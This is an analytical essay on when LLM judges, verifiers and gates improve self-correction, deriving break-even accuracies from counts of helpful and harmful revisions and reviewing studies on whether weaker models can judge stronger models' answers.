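In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), for example, models check their own solutions. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, verifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were both right about 80% of the time. But the 8B verifier rejected 66% of the wrong solutions and 10% of the right ones, while the 70B verifier rejected 13% of the wrong solutions and none of the right ones. Suppose a program revises whatever the verifier rejects, and these rates carry over to the Llama 3.1 8B answers in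 the GSM8K case. Compared with keeping every answer, the program would get about 247 more questions right with the 8B verifier and about 50 more with the 70B verifier. Revising every answer would get 337 more right.

Other models are lenient verifiers too. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check their own answers to medical questions about images, and the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Making a lenient verifier stricter doesn't fully solve the problem. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compared three approaches to self-checking and found that those that missed fewer errors raised more false alarms, and that the corrections that followed still broke more answers than they fixed.

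These verifiers assess one answer at a time. A judge that compares two answers can't approve both, so it can't be lenient in quite this way. It can still favour the initial answer or the revision, and *s* and *t* would measure that bias.

### When harm costs more than repair is worth

So far a spoiled answer has counted as much as a repaired one. In some uses it should count for more, for instance if people have already acted on the initial answer. Let *L* be the number of helpful changes needed to offset one harmful change. Every formula above still holds with *LH* in place of *H*, so the judge must be right on more than *G*/(*G* + *LH*) of discordant pairs to beat always revising, and more than *LH*/(*G* + *LH*) to beat always keeping.

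With *L* = 5, the GSM8K requirement falls from 89.6% to 63.4%. Always revising is still the better fixed policy, but it is easier to beat because each harmful change the judge blocks is worth five repairs. The requirement is lowest, at 50%, when *L* is about 8.7 and the two fixed policies are equally good. Above that, always keeping the first answer is the better fixed policy, and the requirement rises again. On BoolQ, where harmful changes were already more common than repairs, *L* = 5 raises the requirement from 56.6% to 86.7%.

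Zhang's paper includes a similar weight in its formula for the value of a gate, along with a penalty for the computation that revision uses. The experiments cover only the case where harm and recovery count equally and computation carries no penalty.

### Where to set the threshold

A judge that scores both answers provides more information than one that only names a winner. For example, it might be right on 80% of all pairs but on 95% of those where its two scores are far apart. A program can use this by following the better fixed policy (always keeping the first answer or always taking the revision) unless the judge's scores favor the other answer by a large enough margin.

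Let *d* be the judge's score for the revision minus its score for the initial answer. Suppose the judge learned from balanced pairs, in which the correct answer was equally likely to be in either position, as it was for the Truster. If its scores are calibrated, σ(*d*) is the probability that the revision is the correct one when neither answer has a head start, and the corresponding odds are e^*d* to 1. But real discordant pairs aren't balanced. Before the judge reads anything, the odds that the revision is correct are already *G* to *H*. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading both answers are the product of the two,

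(*G*/*H*) × e^*d*.

Accepting the revision pays if these odds are greater than *L*, which means that

*d* > log(*LH*/*G*).

With *L* = 1, the threshold is −2.16 for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and +0.26 for Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ. If the judge scores a GSM8K revision one point below the initial answer, that score alone gives the revision a 27% chance of being the correct one. But helpful changes outnumber harmful ones by almost nine to one, which raises the chance to about 76%, so the program should take the revision despite its lower score. It should go back to the initial answer only if the judge's score alone gives that answer at least an 89.6% chance of being correct, which is the same figure as the break-even accuracy. On BoolQ, the revision has to score at least 0.26 points higher than the initial answer.

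ART keeps whichever answer the Truster scores higher, which sets the threshold at zero. That threshold is best when *G* equals *LH*. For LLaMA 70B with the 13B Asker, a rough count is at most 27 harmful changes, with about 40 more helpful changes than harmful ones. The best threshold is then −0.9 or lower, so the Truster probably undid some revisions that it should have kept.

Calibration is a strong assumption here. When the judge's scores imply 80% confidence on balanced pairs, its preferred answer must be correct 80% of the time, and this must hold for real revisions as well as for the pairs it learned from. If all the judge's score differences are twice as large as they should be, the right threshold is twice as far from zero. If the judge learned from real revisions in their natural proportions, its scores may already reflect how often revisions help, and adding the correction would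 count that twice. It is safer to choose the threshold that works best on a labelled sample of real pairs, then check it on separate questions.

With calibrated scores and the right threshold, a judge can't do worse on average than the better fixed policy, because it departs from that policy only when doing so is more likely to help than hurt. The 89.6% requirement on GSM8K applies when the program follows every verdict. A less accurate judge could still help there if the program used such a threshold, though probably not much, because even a perfect judge would get only 44 more questions right.

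### Gates in 29 models

Zhang's tests of gates on GSM8K were part of a larger study of 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The study also used BoolQ and Corr2Cause, a set of 2,246 questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Not every model has results for every task, which leaves 82 combinations of model and task. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

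The gates use information available before the revision, such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words, its confidence in "yes" over "no", the length of the first answer and whether that answer was in the right format. A gate therefore has to predict what a revision would do, whereas a judge can read the revised answer.

Sometimes the prediction is good enough to help. Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its initial answers, 72.3% after revising all of them, and 86.0% with the gate. By Zhang's counts, the gate let through 276 helpful changes and 106 harmful ones. Given the three accuracies, it must also have blocked at least 448 harmful changes.

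At other times the gate blocks a large gain. Revision raised Qwen3-Coder 30B from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, while the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang's selection procedure kept the gain by selecting revision for every answer. In ten of the 82 cases, however, the procedure's choice was less accurate than the initial answers.

For five cases, Zhang reports both the total changes and the changes the gate let through, so we can compare the gate's accuracy on discordant pairs with the break-even point.

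| Model and task | Helpful changes let through | Harmful changes blocked | Right on discordant pairs | Needed to beat both fixed policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 369 of 381 | 20 of 44 | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 81 of 96 | 23 of 40 | 76.5% | 70.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 191 of 213 | 19 of 49 | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 127 of 130 | 1 of 44 | 73.6% | 74.7% |
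| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, Corr2Cause | 138 of 301 | 17 of 50 | 44.2% | 85.8% |

The last gate let through 46% of the helpful changes and 66% of the harmful ones, so it selected worse than chance. Its final answers still scored 4.7 points higher than the initial ones, because helpful changes were six times as common as harmful ones. Revising a random half of the answers would have done slightly better. Improving on the initial answers therefore doesn't prove that a gate or judge has any skill, so comparing it with always revising is essential.

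### How far to trust these counts

The table combines two sets of records, and Zhang doesn't claim that they cover the same questions. The accuracies agree to within rounding, which suggests that they do but doesn't prove it. Two of the five gates are also recorded as sending every answer for revision, which can't be right if their accuracies differed from that of always revising.

Zhang could recompute accuracy from paired answers in only two of the 82 cases, both on GSM8K. In one, OLMo 3 7B scored the same before and after revision because a rule kept the initial answer by default and no revision replaced it. In the other, about half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first attempts hit a length limit before finishing their reasoning. Models also differed in their prompts and settings. Some of the largest losses may have little to do with reasoning. Devstral 2, for example, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%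 on BoolQ. That is far below chance for yes-or-no questions, which suggests a problem with the format or with how the model read the instruction.

The wording of the instruction affects accuracy even when the format works. Zhang had 11 models revise the same initial BoolQ answers under five instructions, which ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and the forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. *G* and *H* therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model and the task, so rewording the prompt can move the break-even point.

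Much the same is true of gates that consist only of an instruction. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) studied yes-or-no decisions that models could revise after learning that someone disagreed. Telling models to revise only on the evidence helped when the disagreement came without an argument, but helped less when it came with one. The paper recommends testing such a gate separately for each model, prompt and kind of disagreement.

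### A gate with the break-even rule built in

*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) applies the break-even rule to financial questions, using a gate that decides whether to repair a draft answer. Guo, Liang and colleagues split each correct answer into the facts it must state, so a draft can be partly right. From labelled examples they measure *f*, the share of missed facts that a repair recovers, and *d*, the share of correct facts that it damages (a different *d* from the score difference above). If a draft misses a share *m* of its facts, the expected gain from repair is *mf* − (1 − *m*)*d*. The gate therefore allows repair when its estimate of *m* is at least *d*/(*f* + *d*).

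On FinRank, which tests whether answers are based on the right passages, repair recovered 14.2% of missed facts and damaged 9.5% of correct ones, so the gate allowed repair once the estimated miss rate reached about 40%. On FinQA, which tests calculation from financial reports, repair recovered only 6.8% and damaged 8.1%, which raised the threshold to about 54%. The thresholds varied more between benchmarks than between models.

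The gate raised the share of correctly stated facts by 0.8 to 1.5 points on the three benchmarks, compared with repairing every draft. The gate's imperfect information limits this modest gain. The model checks its draft against the evidence before deciding, but the resulting estimate of *m* correlated at only 0.51 with the true value. The rule also assumes that *f* and *d* are the same for good and bad drafts. In a test of Qwen3 14B on FinRank, accuracy was 31.1% for the drafts, 30.4% when the system repaired all of them and 35.6% with the gate. FinRank has only 135 test questions, so the gate's advantage over always repairing is seven questions. Accuracy fell to 27.4% when the model could rewrite the whole answer instead of making a limited edit.

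### Acceptance rules measured directly

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) is one of the few papers to compare all three policies, though only for answers that a detector had flagged. LLaMA 2 7B Chat answered 367 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions correctly. The detector flagged 540 of its answers as probably wrong, and the model tried those questions again. Replacing every flagged answer with the new one raised the number correct to 375. Two rules that chose between the old and new answers gave totals of 379 and 382. None of these gains was statistically significant, and the largest had a *p*-value of 0.09.

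The second attempts repaired 58 answers and spoiled 50. If the two rules chose among the same attempts, as the paper's description implies, they were right in about 57% and 60% of the 108 cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. Always replacing the first answer would have been right in 54% of them. Both rules therefore cleared the break-even point, but not by much. A perfect choice would have reached 425 right answers.

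The better rule used a test that turns the equations in a solution into a small program, changes one number in the question, and runs the program to predict the new answer. The model then answers the changed question, and if the two results match, the solution gains support. In one problem, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she uses seven and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 in its first step and got $82 instead of $18. When the price was changed to $5, the program taken from its solution predicted $205, but the model answered $450.

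Of the solutions Hegde could test, 31.6% were correct, compared with 60.6% of those with support. A mismatch was much weaker evidence, because 45.5% of correct solutions also failed to match. The rule therefore counted support in a solution's favour but never a mismatch against it. Because of this caution, the test decided the choice on only 90 questions.

Hegde also derives a break-even condition for the detector. If a second attempt repairs a share *R* of the flagged wrong answers and damages a share *D* of the flagged right ones, replacing them helps only if more than *D*/(*R* + *D*) of the flagged answers are wrong. With *R* at 12.3% and *D* at 74.6%, the threshold is 85.9%, and 87.6% of the answers the detector flagged were wrong. With the same number of second attempts, perfect detection would have added an estimated 66 correct answers, or about five percentage points. Hegde concludes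 that the main obstacle is repair. This conclusion may be specific to the model tested, a weak one from 2023 that got 72% of the questions wrong and seldom did better on a second try.

A rule can also require evidence that the revision is an improvement. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) uses such a rule in translating mathematics into a formal language that a computer can check. A new version replaces the old one only if it passes every check, gets measurably closer to acceptance by the proof checker, or fixes at least one faulty part without introducing a new fault. Requiring this evidence makes sense when harmful changes are common or serious. When helpful changes outnumber harmful ones, as in the GSM8K case above, a rule this strict could reject more good revisions than bad ones.

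### Finding the counts in practice

Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to calculate the break-even point. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows this with a result from Huang and colleagues, in which self-correction reduced GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K questions from 191 to 183. Harmful changes must have outnumbered helpful ones by eight, but there could have been eight harmful changes and no helpful ones, or 17 and nine. No judge could improve on the initial answers in the first case, but in the second a judge would help if it was right on more than 65% of discordant pairs.

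To find *G* and *H*, someone has to check answers on a sample of questions, but only where the revision changes the answer. Bui and Mai use this to check fewer answers when choosing between review procedures. On batches of 700 MMLU questions, their method needed 223 answer keys on average to find a procedure guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the best one for that batch.

Small samples leave the break-even point uncertain. Even the 281 discordant pairs in the BoolQ case narrow it only to between about 51% and 62%. Counts from one set of questions also may not apply to another. Reitich measured recovery and harm rates on arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, then changed the mix of levels. Predictions based on the overall rates could fail, and predictions based on separate rates for each level were more accurate on average. On GSM8K, however, easily visible features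 of a question were poor predictors of whether revision would help, so it is hard to know in advance which groups to separate.

The break-even point also depends on which model writes the second answer. In one of Bui and Mai's tests, Haiku 5.5 answered 1,000 MMLU questions and got 786 right. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which had each scored 803 working alone, then read those answers and gave their own. Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 wrong answers and spoiled 122 right ones, for a total of 762, while GPT-5.4 mini corrected 93 and spoiled 66, for a total of 813. GPT-5.4 mini is therefore the better reviewer when there is no judge. With a judge that is as good at accepting corrections as at rejecting new errors, Haiku 4.5 would be the better choice only if the judge chose correctly in more than about 92% of the pairs where exactly one answer is right. Above that level, the judge would block enough of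 Haiku 4.5's extra errors for its five extra corrections to outweigh the rest.

Checking only the cases where two policies disagree shows which is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is. Bui and Mai also compared two policies for choosing the figure for 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The policies disagreed on five reports, and checking those five showed that they were equally accurate. Checking the other 43 showed that each was right on only eight of the 48.

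## Can a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers?

A "weaker" model here is one that is worse at solving the problems, and it is often but not always smaller. The 13B Truster judged answers from GPT-4, a far stronger model, but the gains were too small to show whether a weak judge can help a strong generator.

A weaker model may be able to judge a stronger model's answers because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Most people would struggle to find the two prime factors of 8,633, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Solutions to SAT problems are also easier to check than to find, which is probably why self-correction did so well there. Comparing two answers may be even easier, because the judge can go straight to the step where they differ.

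The case against using a weaker judge is that most answers can't be checked so quickly. A judge that doesn't know the law can't pick the right option on a law exam by reading two confident explanations. It has to answer the question itself, and if it can't, its choice is little better than a guess. It may even do worse than guessing if it trusts its own wrong answer and rejects the right one.

### Fifteen models check one another's answers

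In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check their own and one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. Fourteen were open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level exam questions and 901 questions that require reasoning in ordinary language.

Each model answered every question 64 times. The share of correct answers, averaged over all 15 models, measured how easy the question was. Each model then acted as a verifier, reading eight answers per question from every model, four right and four wrong where possible. For each answer, it wrote out its reasoning and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" without seeing the answer key.

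A verifier's true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, which is 0.5 for a verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or decides at random.

Verifiers rejected more correct answers on harder questions, which lowered their true positive rate, while their true negative rate showed no consistent trend. This may be because verifiers, judging by their written reasoning, tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. A verifier that gets the problem wrong will then reject a correct answer because it doesn't match its own. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to look for such mistakes in cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct answer, and it found them in 39.1% of those cases on hard problems. Faulty solutions are therefore an important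 cause, but most of the wrongful rejections on hard problems had another cause, unless GPT-4.1-mini missed many of the mistakes.

A verifier that judges answers by whether they match its own can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, and if generators pick the two wrong options equally often, it accepts about half of the wrong answers. Its true positive rate is then 0, its true negative rate is about 0.5, and its balanced accuracy is about 0.25. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 0.5 on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which have only three options, but not in mathematics, where two wrong answers seldom coincide.

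The generator's strength mainly affected the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong answers the verifier rejected. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. For a fair comparison, the researchers used only problems on which every generator had given at least one wrong answer. The same pattern appeared in the other two subjects and with nearly every verifier. It also held for a 235B verifier and when the researchers changed the verification prompt.

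Qwen3 32B is less than half the size of Qwen2.5 72B but better at math. On problems that the average model solved 20–30% of the time, Qwen3 32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5 72B about 40%. So when Qwen2.5 72B checks Qwen3 32B's answers, a weaker solver is checking a stronger one.

Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to see. Wrong answers from weak generators often contradict themselves, contain basic arithmetic errors or never reach a final answer. Zhou and colleagues checked 98,782 wrong answers and found these faults less often in those from stronger models. A strong model might instead overlook one case early on and then reason correctly from there, leaving no obvious error for a verifier to catch. Errors in the answer keys could also explain some of the drop in how often verifiers catch mistakes. If a key is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as a mistake,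 and so does the verifier's decision to accept it. But that would not explain why the visible faults are rarer in stronger models' answers.

### When a better verifier is worth having

Averaged over all questions, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, and the relation was nearly linear. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also reports that models better at solving problems are generally better at checking answers. Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by difficulty is more informative, because it shows that the relation is nearly linear mainly for questions of medium difficulty.

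On questions of medium difficulty, which the average model solved 40–50% of the time, verifiers' solving ability and balanced accuracy had a correlation above 0.9. Even on these questions, stronger solvers were only modestly better verifiers. In mathematics, Qwen3 32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, compared with about 0.70 for a verifier that solved half of them.

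On hard mathematics problems, verifiers' balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 to 0.7 as they became more capable. Qwen3 32B solved these problems 50% more often than Qwen2.5 72B but was no better at checking answers to them. None of the 15 models was good at solving these problems, so a much stronger verifier might have scored higher.

Being able to solve a problem helps a model judge answers to it but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their balanced accuracies when judging answers to those problems differed by about 0.1. A model can know the right answer and still accept a well-written wrong one.

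A related test compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5 7B as filters, which discard the answers they reject. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest and hardest problems and when the generator was strong. In those cases, neither filter improved accuracy by more than about 10 points, so the smaller gap doesn't show that small verifiers work well.

Most of these verifiers did not reason at length before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with two that did, the thinking versions of Qwen3 8B and 32B. Unlike the other verifiers, these two were better at catching errors on easy problems than on hard ones. But they too caught fewer errors when the generator was stronger.

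### From two verdicts to a choice

A program could accept a revision only if a verifier rejects the initial answer and passes the revision. An illustrative calculation shows how the two true negative rates above would affect this rule. It assumes that the verifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 and that its errors on the two answers are independent.

To accept a helpful change, the verifier must reject a wrong first answer and pass a right revision. With a true negative rate of 0.68, it does both with a probability of 0.68 × 0.9, or 61%. To accept a harmful change, it must reject a right first answer and pass a wrong revision, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.32, or 3%. The last row applies these rates to Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ, where revision made 122 helpful changes and 159 harmful ones.

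| | True negative rate 0.68 | True negative rate 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful changes accepted | 61% | 15% |
| Harmful changes accepted | 3% | 8% |
| Discordant pairs with the same verdict on both answers | 36% | 76% |
| Right answers gained over always keeping, with the BoolQ counts | about 70 | about 5 |

At a true negative rate of 0.17, the verifier rarely does damage but is nearly useless. In about three quarters of the discordant pairs, it gives both answers the same verdict, usually "correct", so the program keeps the initial answer by default. The rule does worse than always keeping the initial answer if harmful changes outnumber helpful ones by more than 1.8 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 at a true negative rate of 0.68.

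When most changes are helpful, as they were for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K (381 helpful, 44 harmful), the program should take the revision unless the verifier passes the initial answer and rejects the revision. This rule would give about 15 more right answers than always revising if the verifier had the higher true negative rate, but about 25 fewer if it had the lower one, because it would then block more helpful changes than harmful ones.

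### Why the two verdicts are not independent

The verifier's mistakes on an answer and its revision are unlikely to be independent, because both address the same question and the revision often keeps much of the original text. Suppose a verifier checking the loyalty-card problem also forgets to subtract the $4 in rewards and gets $35. That one mistake will make it pass the $35 answer and reject the $31 revision. If it gets a third figure, it will probably reject both, and if it simply finds this kind of calculation convincing, it may pass both.

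These cases affect the rule differently, but there is a limit to how much they can matter. Let *q* be the probability that the verifier is wrong about both answers in a discordant pair. Being wrong about both is exactly what it takes to accept a harmful change, so the rule accepts a share *q* of those. It accepts a helpful change when the verifier is wrong about neither answer, which has the probability

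true positive rate + true negative rate − 1 + *q*.

This assumes that the verifier's two rates and *q* are the same for helpful and harmful pairs. The gap between the two acceptance rates is then fixed, however the errors are related, at 58 percentage points for a true negative rate of 0.68 and 7 points for 0.17. The verifier rejects only 10% of right answers, so *q* can't exceed 0.1. The rule would therefore accept between 58% and 68% of helpful changes in the first case and between 7% and 17% in the second. In both cases, it would accept between 0% and 10% of harmful changes. Dependence between the errors changes the numbers in the table, but a verifier with a true negative rate of 0.17 is still poor.

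A bigger uncertainty is whether the rates would carry over to revisions, since Zhou and colleagues measured them on separate first attempts. A wrong revision may be more persuasive than a wrong first attempt if the generator has removed the obvious faults, or less persuasive if it has added an unnecessary complication. Discordant pairs also come from questions that the generator gets right only some of the time, so the true positive rate on them may be lower than the average.

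### Checking olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for judges. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions, in numbered steps, to recent problems from mathematical competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Most of the problems ask for a proof. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees, spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper support or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this strict standard, 58% of the steps were right.

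Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models check its own solutions. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model got right (the solve rate) with the share it judged the same way the annotators did (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher in all but a few cases. They conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check.

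This comparison is much weaker than it looks. If a share *a* of the steps is right, the verification rate is

*a* × true positive rate + (1 − *a*) × true negative rate.

A verifier that accepts every step has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so its verification rate equals the solve rate, *a*. Beating the solve rate therefore shows only that a verifier does better than accepting everything. When most steps are wrong, rejecting everything scores higher, at 1 − *a*. A verifier should be compared with the better of these two strategies, just as a judge of revisions has to beat both always keeping the first answer and always replacing it.

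The paper's overall rates show how little it can take to clear the lower bar. The agreement figures below are calculated from those rates and the 58% of steps that were right. They cover all three generators' solutions, whereas the test above used each model's own.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Agreement with annotators | Balanced accuracy on whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
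| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% | 78% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 61% | 57% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 58% | 50% |

Llama 3.3 70B missed nine in ten wrong steps, yet its rate of agreement with the annotators was higher than the share of steps that were right. GPT-5's result is much more convincing, since it caught 79% of the wrong steps and wrongly rejected only 6% of the right ones. But GPT-5 is one of the strongest verifiers here, so we can't infer much about weak verifiers from its success.

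Weak verifiers mostly failed by accepting nearly every step. The ranking of the 23 generative verifiers roughly matched their ability to solve hard mathematics problems. One of them, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro generalized an identity to every input after proving it for only one. It also accepted a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that omitted a case. In both proofs, the flawed step seems sound unless the verifier checks for what is missing.

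How easily mistakes were caught also depended on which model had made them. All three models that wrote solutions caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily, and Claude Sonnet 4 was poor at finding the other two models' mistakes. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result for much weaker generators, although the two research teams overlap.

The best evidence in *Hard2Verify* that a weaker model can judge a stronger one comes from gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model that is presumably weaker at math than GPT-5. It passed 90% of the fully correct solutions and rejected 77% of the flawed ones, and it beat Claude Sonnet 4 overall. But its reasons were often wrong: when asked for the first mistake in a flawed solution, it named the right step only 40% of the time. This may not matter much for choosing between two answers, because the program uses only the verdict.

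Two details make the figure for gpt-oss-20B less impressive. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct, so its true positive rate is based on few cases. Also, 68 of the 158 flawed solutions came from Claude Sonnet 4, whose mistakes were the easiest to catch.

A small judge can partly compensate by thinking for longer. Pandit and colleagues scored verifiers by the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is low if either rate is low. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high lifted gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9 and gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts by gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that checking a proof is sequential, so spending more time on each step helps more than repeating quick checks.

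### Ranking a pair

A judge that ranks two answers must prefer one, even when a verifier checking each answer alone would pass both or reject both. But the judge can use the disagreement between the answers as a clue. In the loyalty-card problem, the two solutions differ over the $4, so the judge only has to decide whether to subtract it.

A program can turn a verifier into a ranking judge by preferring the answer that the verifier accepts and choosing at random when both verdicts are the same. Its accuracy on discordant pairs then equals the verifier's balanced accuracy, whether or not the verifier's errors are independent. That is 79% for the verifier with a true negative rate of 0.68 and 53.5% for the one with 0.17. A judge that reads both answers together must beat this figure for the comparison to add anything.

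Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested ranking directly in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. This gave 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Comparing a right and a wrong answer from the same model is unusually close to judging a revision, although neither answer in a pair is a revision of the other.

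Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. It got credit only if it chose the right answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. With a prompt that asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. It scored 56.6% with a prompt that had it write its own answer first and then analyse both candidates.

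That description is too harsh, because a judge that chose at random would pick the right answer in both orders for only 25% of the pairs. The scoring rule is reasonable for finding judges that can reliably identify the right answer, but a program must choose even when the judge's two verdicts conflict. If the program chose at random in those cases, its choices using GPT-4o with the better prompt would be right in at least 56.6% of pairs, and in 78.3% if all of GPT-4o's failures were conflicting verdicts. The true figure is somewhere in that range, and it can determine whether the judge clears the break-even point.

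Skywork's reward model, a small judge trained from Llama 3.1 8B, ranked 62.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 40.9% as a prompted judge. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that training can enable a weak model to judge a stronger one. But part of the difference comes from the scoring. A reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the order of the answers can't change its ranking. Its chance level is 50%, while a prompted judge's can be as low as 25%. Skywork's model beat chance overall but scored exactly 50% on coding.

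### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions used to make the pairs. The table shows the percentage of questions each model solved and the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | Maths: solved | Maths: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged | All: solved | All: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
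| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

(The paper gives Llama's score for solving mathematics as 63.3 and its score for reasoning as 67.9. These appear to be the wrong way round, because only the reverse order corresponds to whole numbers of questions.)

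Each model's average score as a judge was close to its average score as a solver, and the paper concludes that the two abilities are closely related. In the two subjects shown here, however, all four models were better at judging mathematics answers than at solving the problems, and worse at judging code than at writing it. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% of the coding problems but judged code answers about as well as random guessing would.

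A judge can find a wrong step in a calculation by reading it. Code is harder to judge because a program can look right and fail only on an unusual input, which the judge has to imagine if it can't run the code. Reasoning models largely overcame this weakness. On the coding pairs, o3-mini scored 100% at its highest effort setting and DeepSeek-R1 scored 93%. Over all subjects, o3-mini scored 80.9%.

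The percentages for solving and judging aren't strictly comparable, because a judge can get some pairs right by guessing, while a solver can almost never guess the answer to an open-ended problem. Llama 3.1 405B's small advantage in judging over solving mathematics is therefore weak evidence that checking was easier. The 16-point and 27-point advantages for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are more persuasive, even with only 56 pairs.

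In one comparison, a weaker model judged a stronger model's answers better than the stronger model did. The researchers made a second set of 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had outscored GPT-4o as both a solver and a judge on the first set, made from GPT-4o's answers. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on the first set to 44.8% on the second, where GPT-4o scored 53.9%. This result is largely due to selection, because the second set contained only questions that Claude had answered both correctly and incorrectly. The same selection produces the discordant pairs in refinement. A model that is weaker overall can therefore be the better judge on questions that the generator answers inconsistently.

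### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge can agree well with people overall and still struggle to grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on 1,200 answers by language models. Some of the questions came from BFF-Bench, a difficult new set covering subjects such as accounting standards, bond yields and deferred tax. They found that a judge's ability to grade other answers to a question was strongly connected to its ability to answer the question itself.

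Each verdict was on a single answer, so this is evidence about verifying answers more than about ranking them. The *No Free Labels* datasets keep pairwise comparisons in a separate set. The human graders also marked several of GPT-4o's answers "Not sure".

In refinement, a judge's average accuracy can be misleading because discordant pairs are concentrated among the hard questions. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of the time on questions it can answer and 60% of the time on the rest. If it can answer 80% of all questions, its average accuracy is 88%. But if it can answer only half of the questions that produce discordant pairs, its accuracy on those is 77.5%. In the GSM8K case with a break-even point of 89.6%, even 88% would be too low. On a task with a break-even point of 80%, someone relying on the 88% average would adopt a judge that makes the results worse.

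Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. That works for grading models on a fixed set of questions, but it doesn't help in choosing between two answers to a new question, because anyone who already had the correct answer could use it instead. The nearest substitute is to give the judge relevant facts, such as those the Truster apparently lacked on StrategyQA. However, judges don't always follow the supplied facts when these conflict with what they learned in training.

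### Stronger judges, older answers

Judges have improved a great deal since 2024. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists two JudgeBench scores for each of several recent models. The first is 93.5% for Kimi K3, 90.9% for Qwen 3.6 27B, 88.3% for Gemma 4 31B and 71.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These scores probably cover only the benchmark's 154 knowledge pairs, because all four correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 154, while 93.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number out of the full 350. On the knowledge pairs, GPT-4o had scored 50.6% and o3-mini at its highest setting 67.5%, though the comparison is fair only if the scoring rule is the same.

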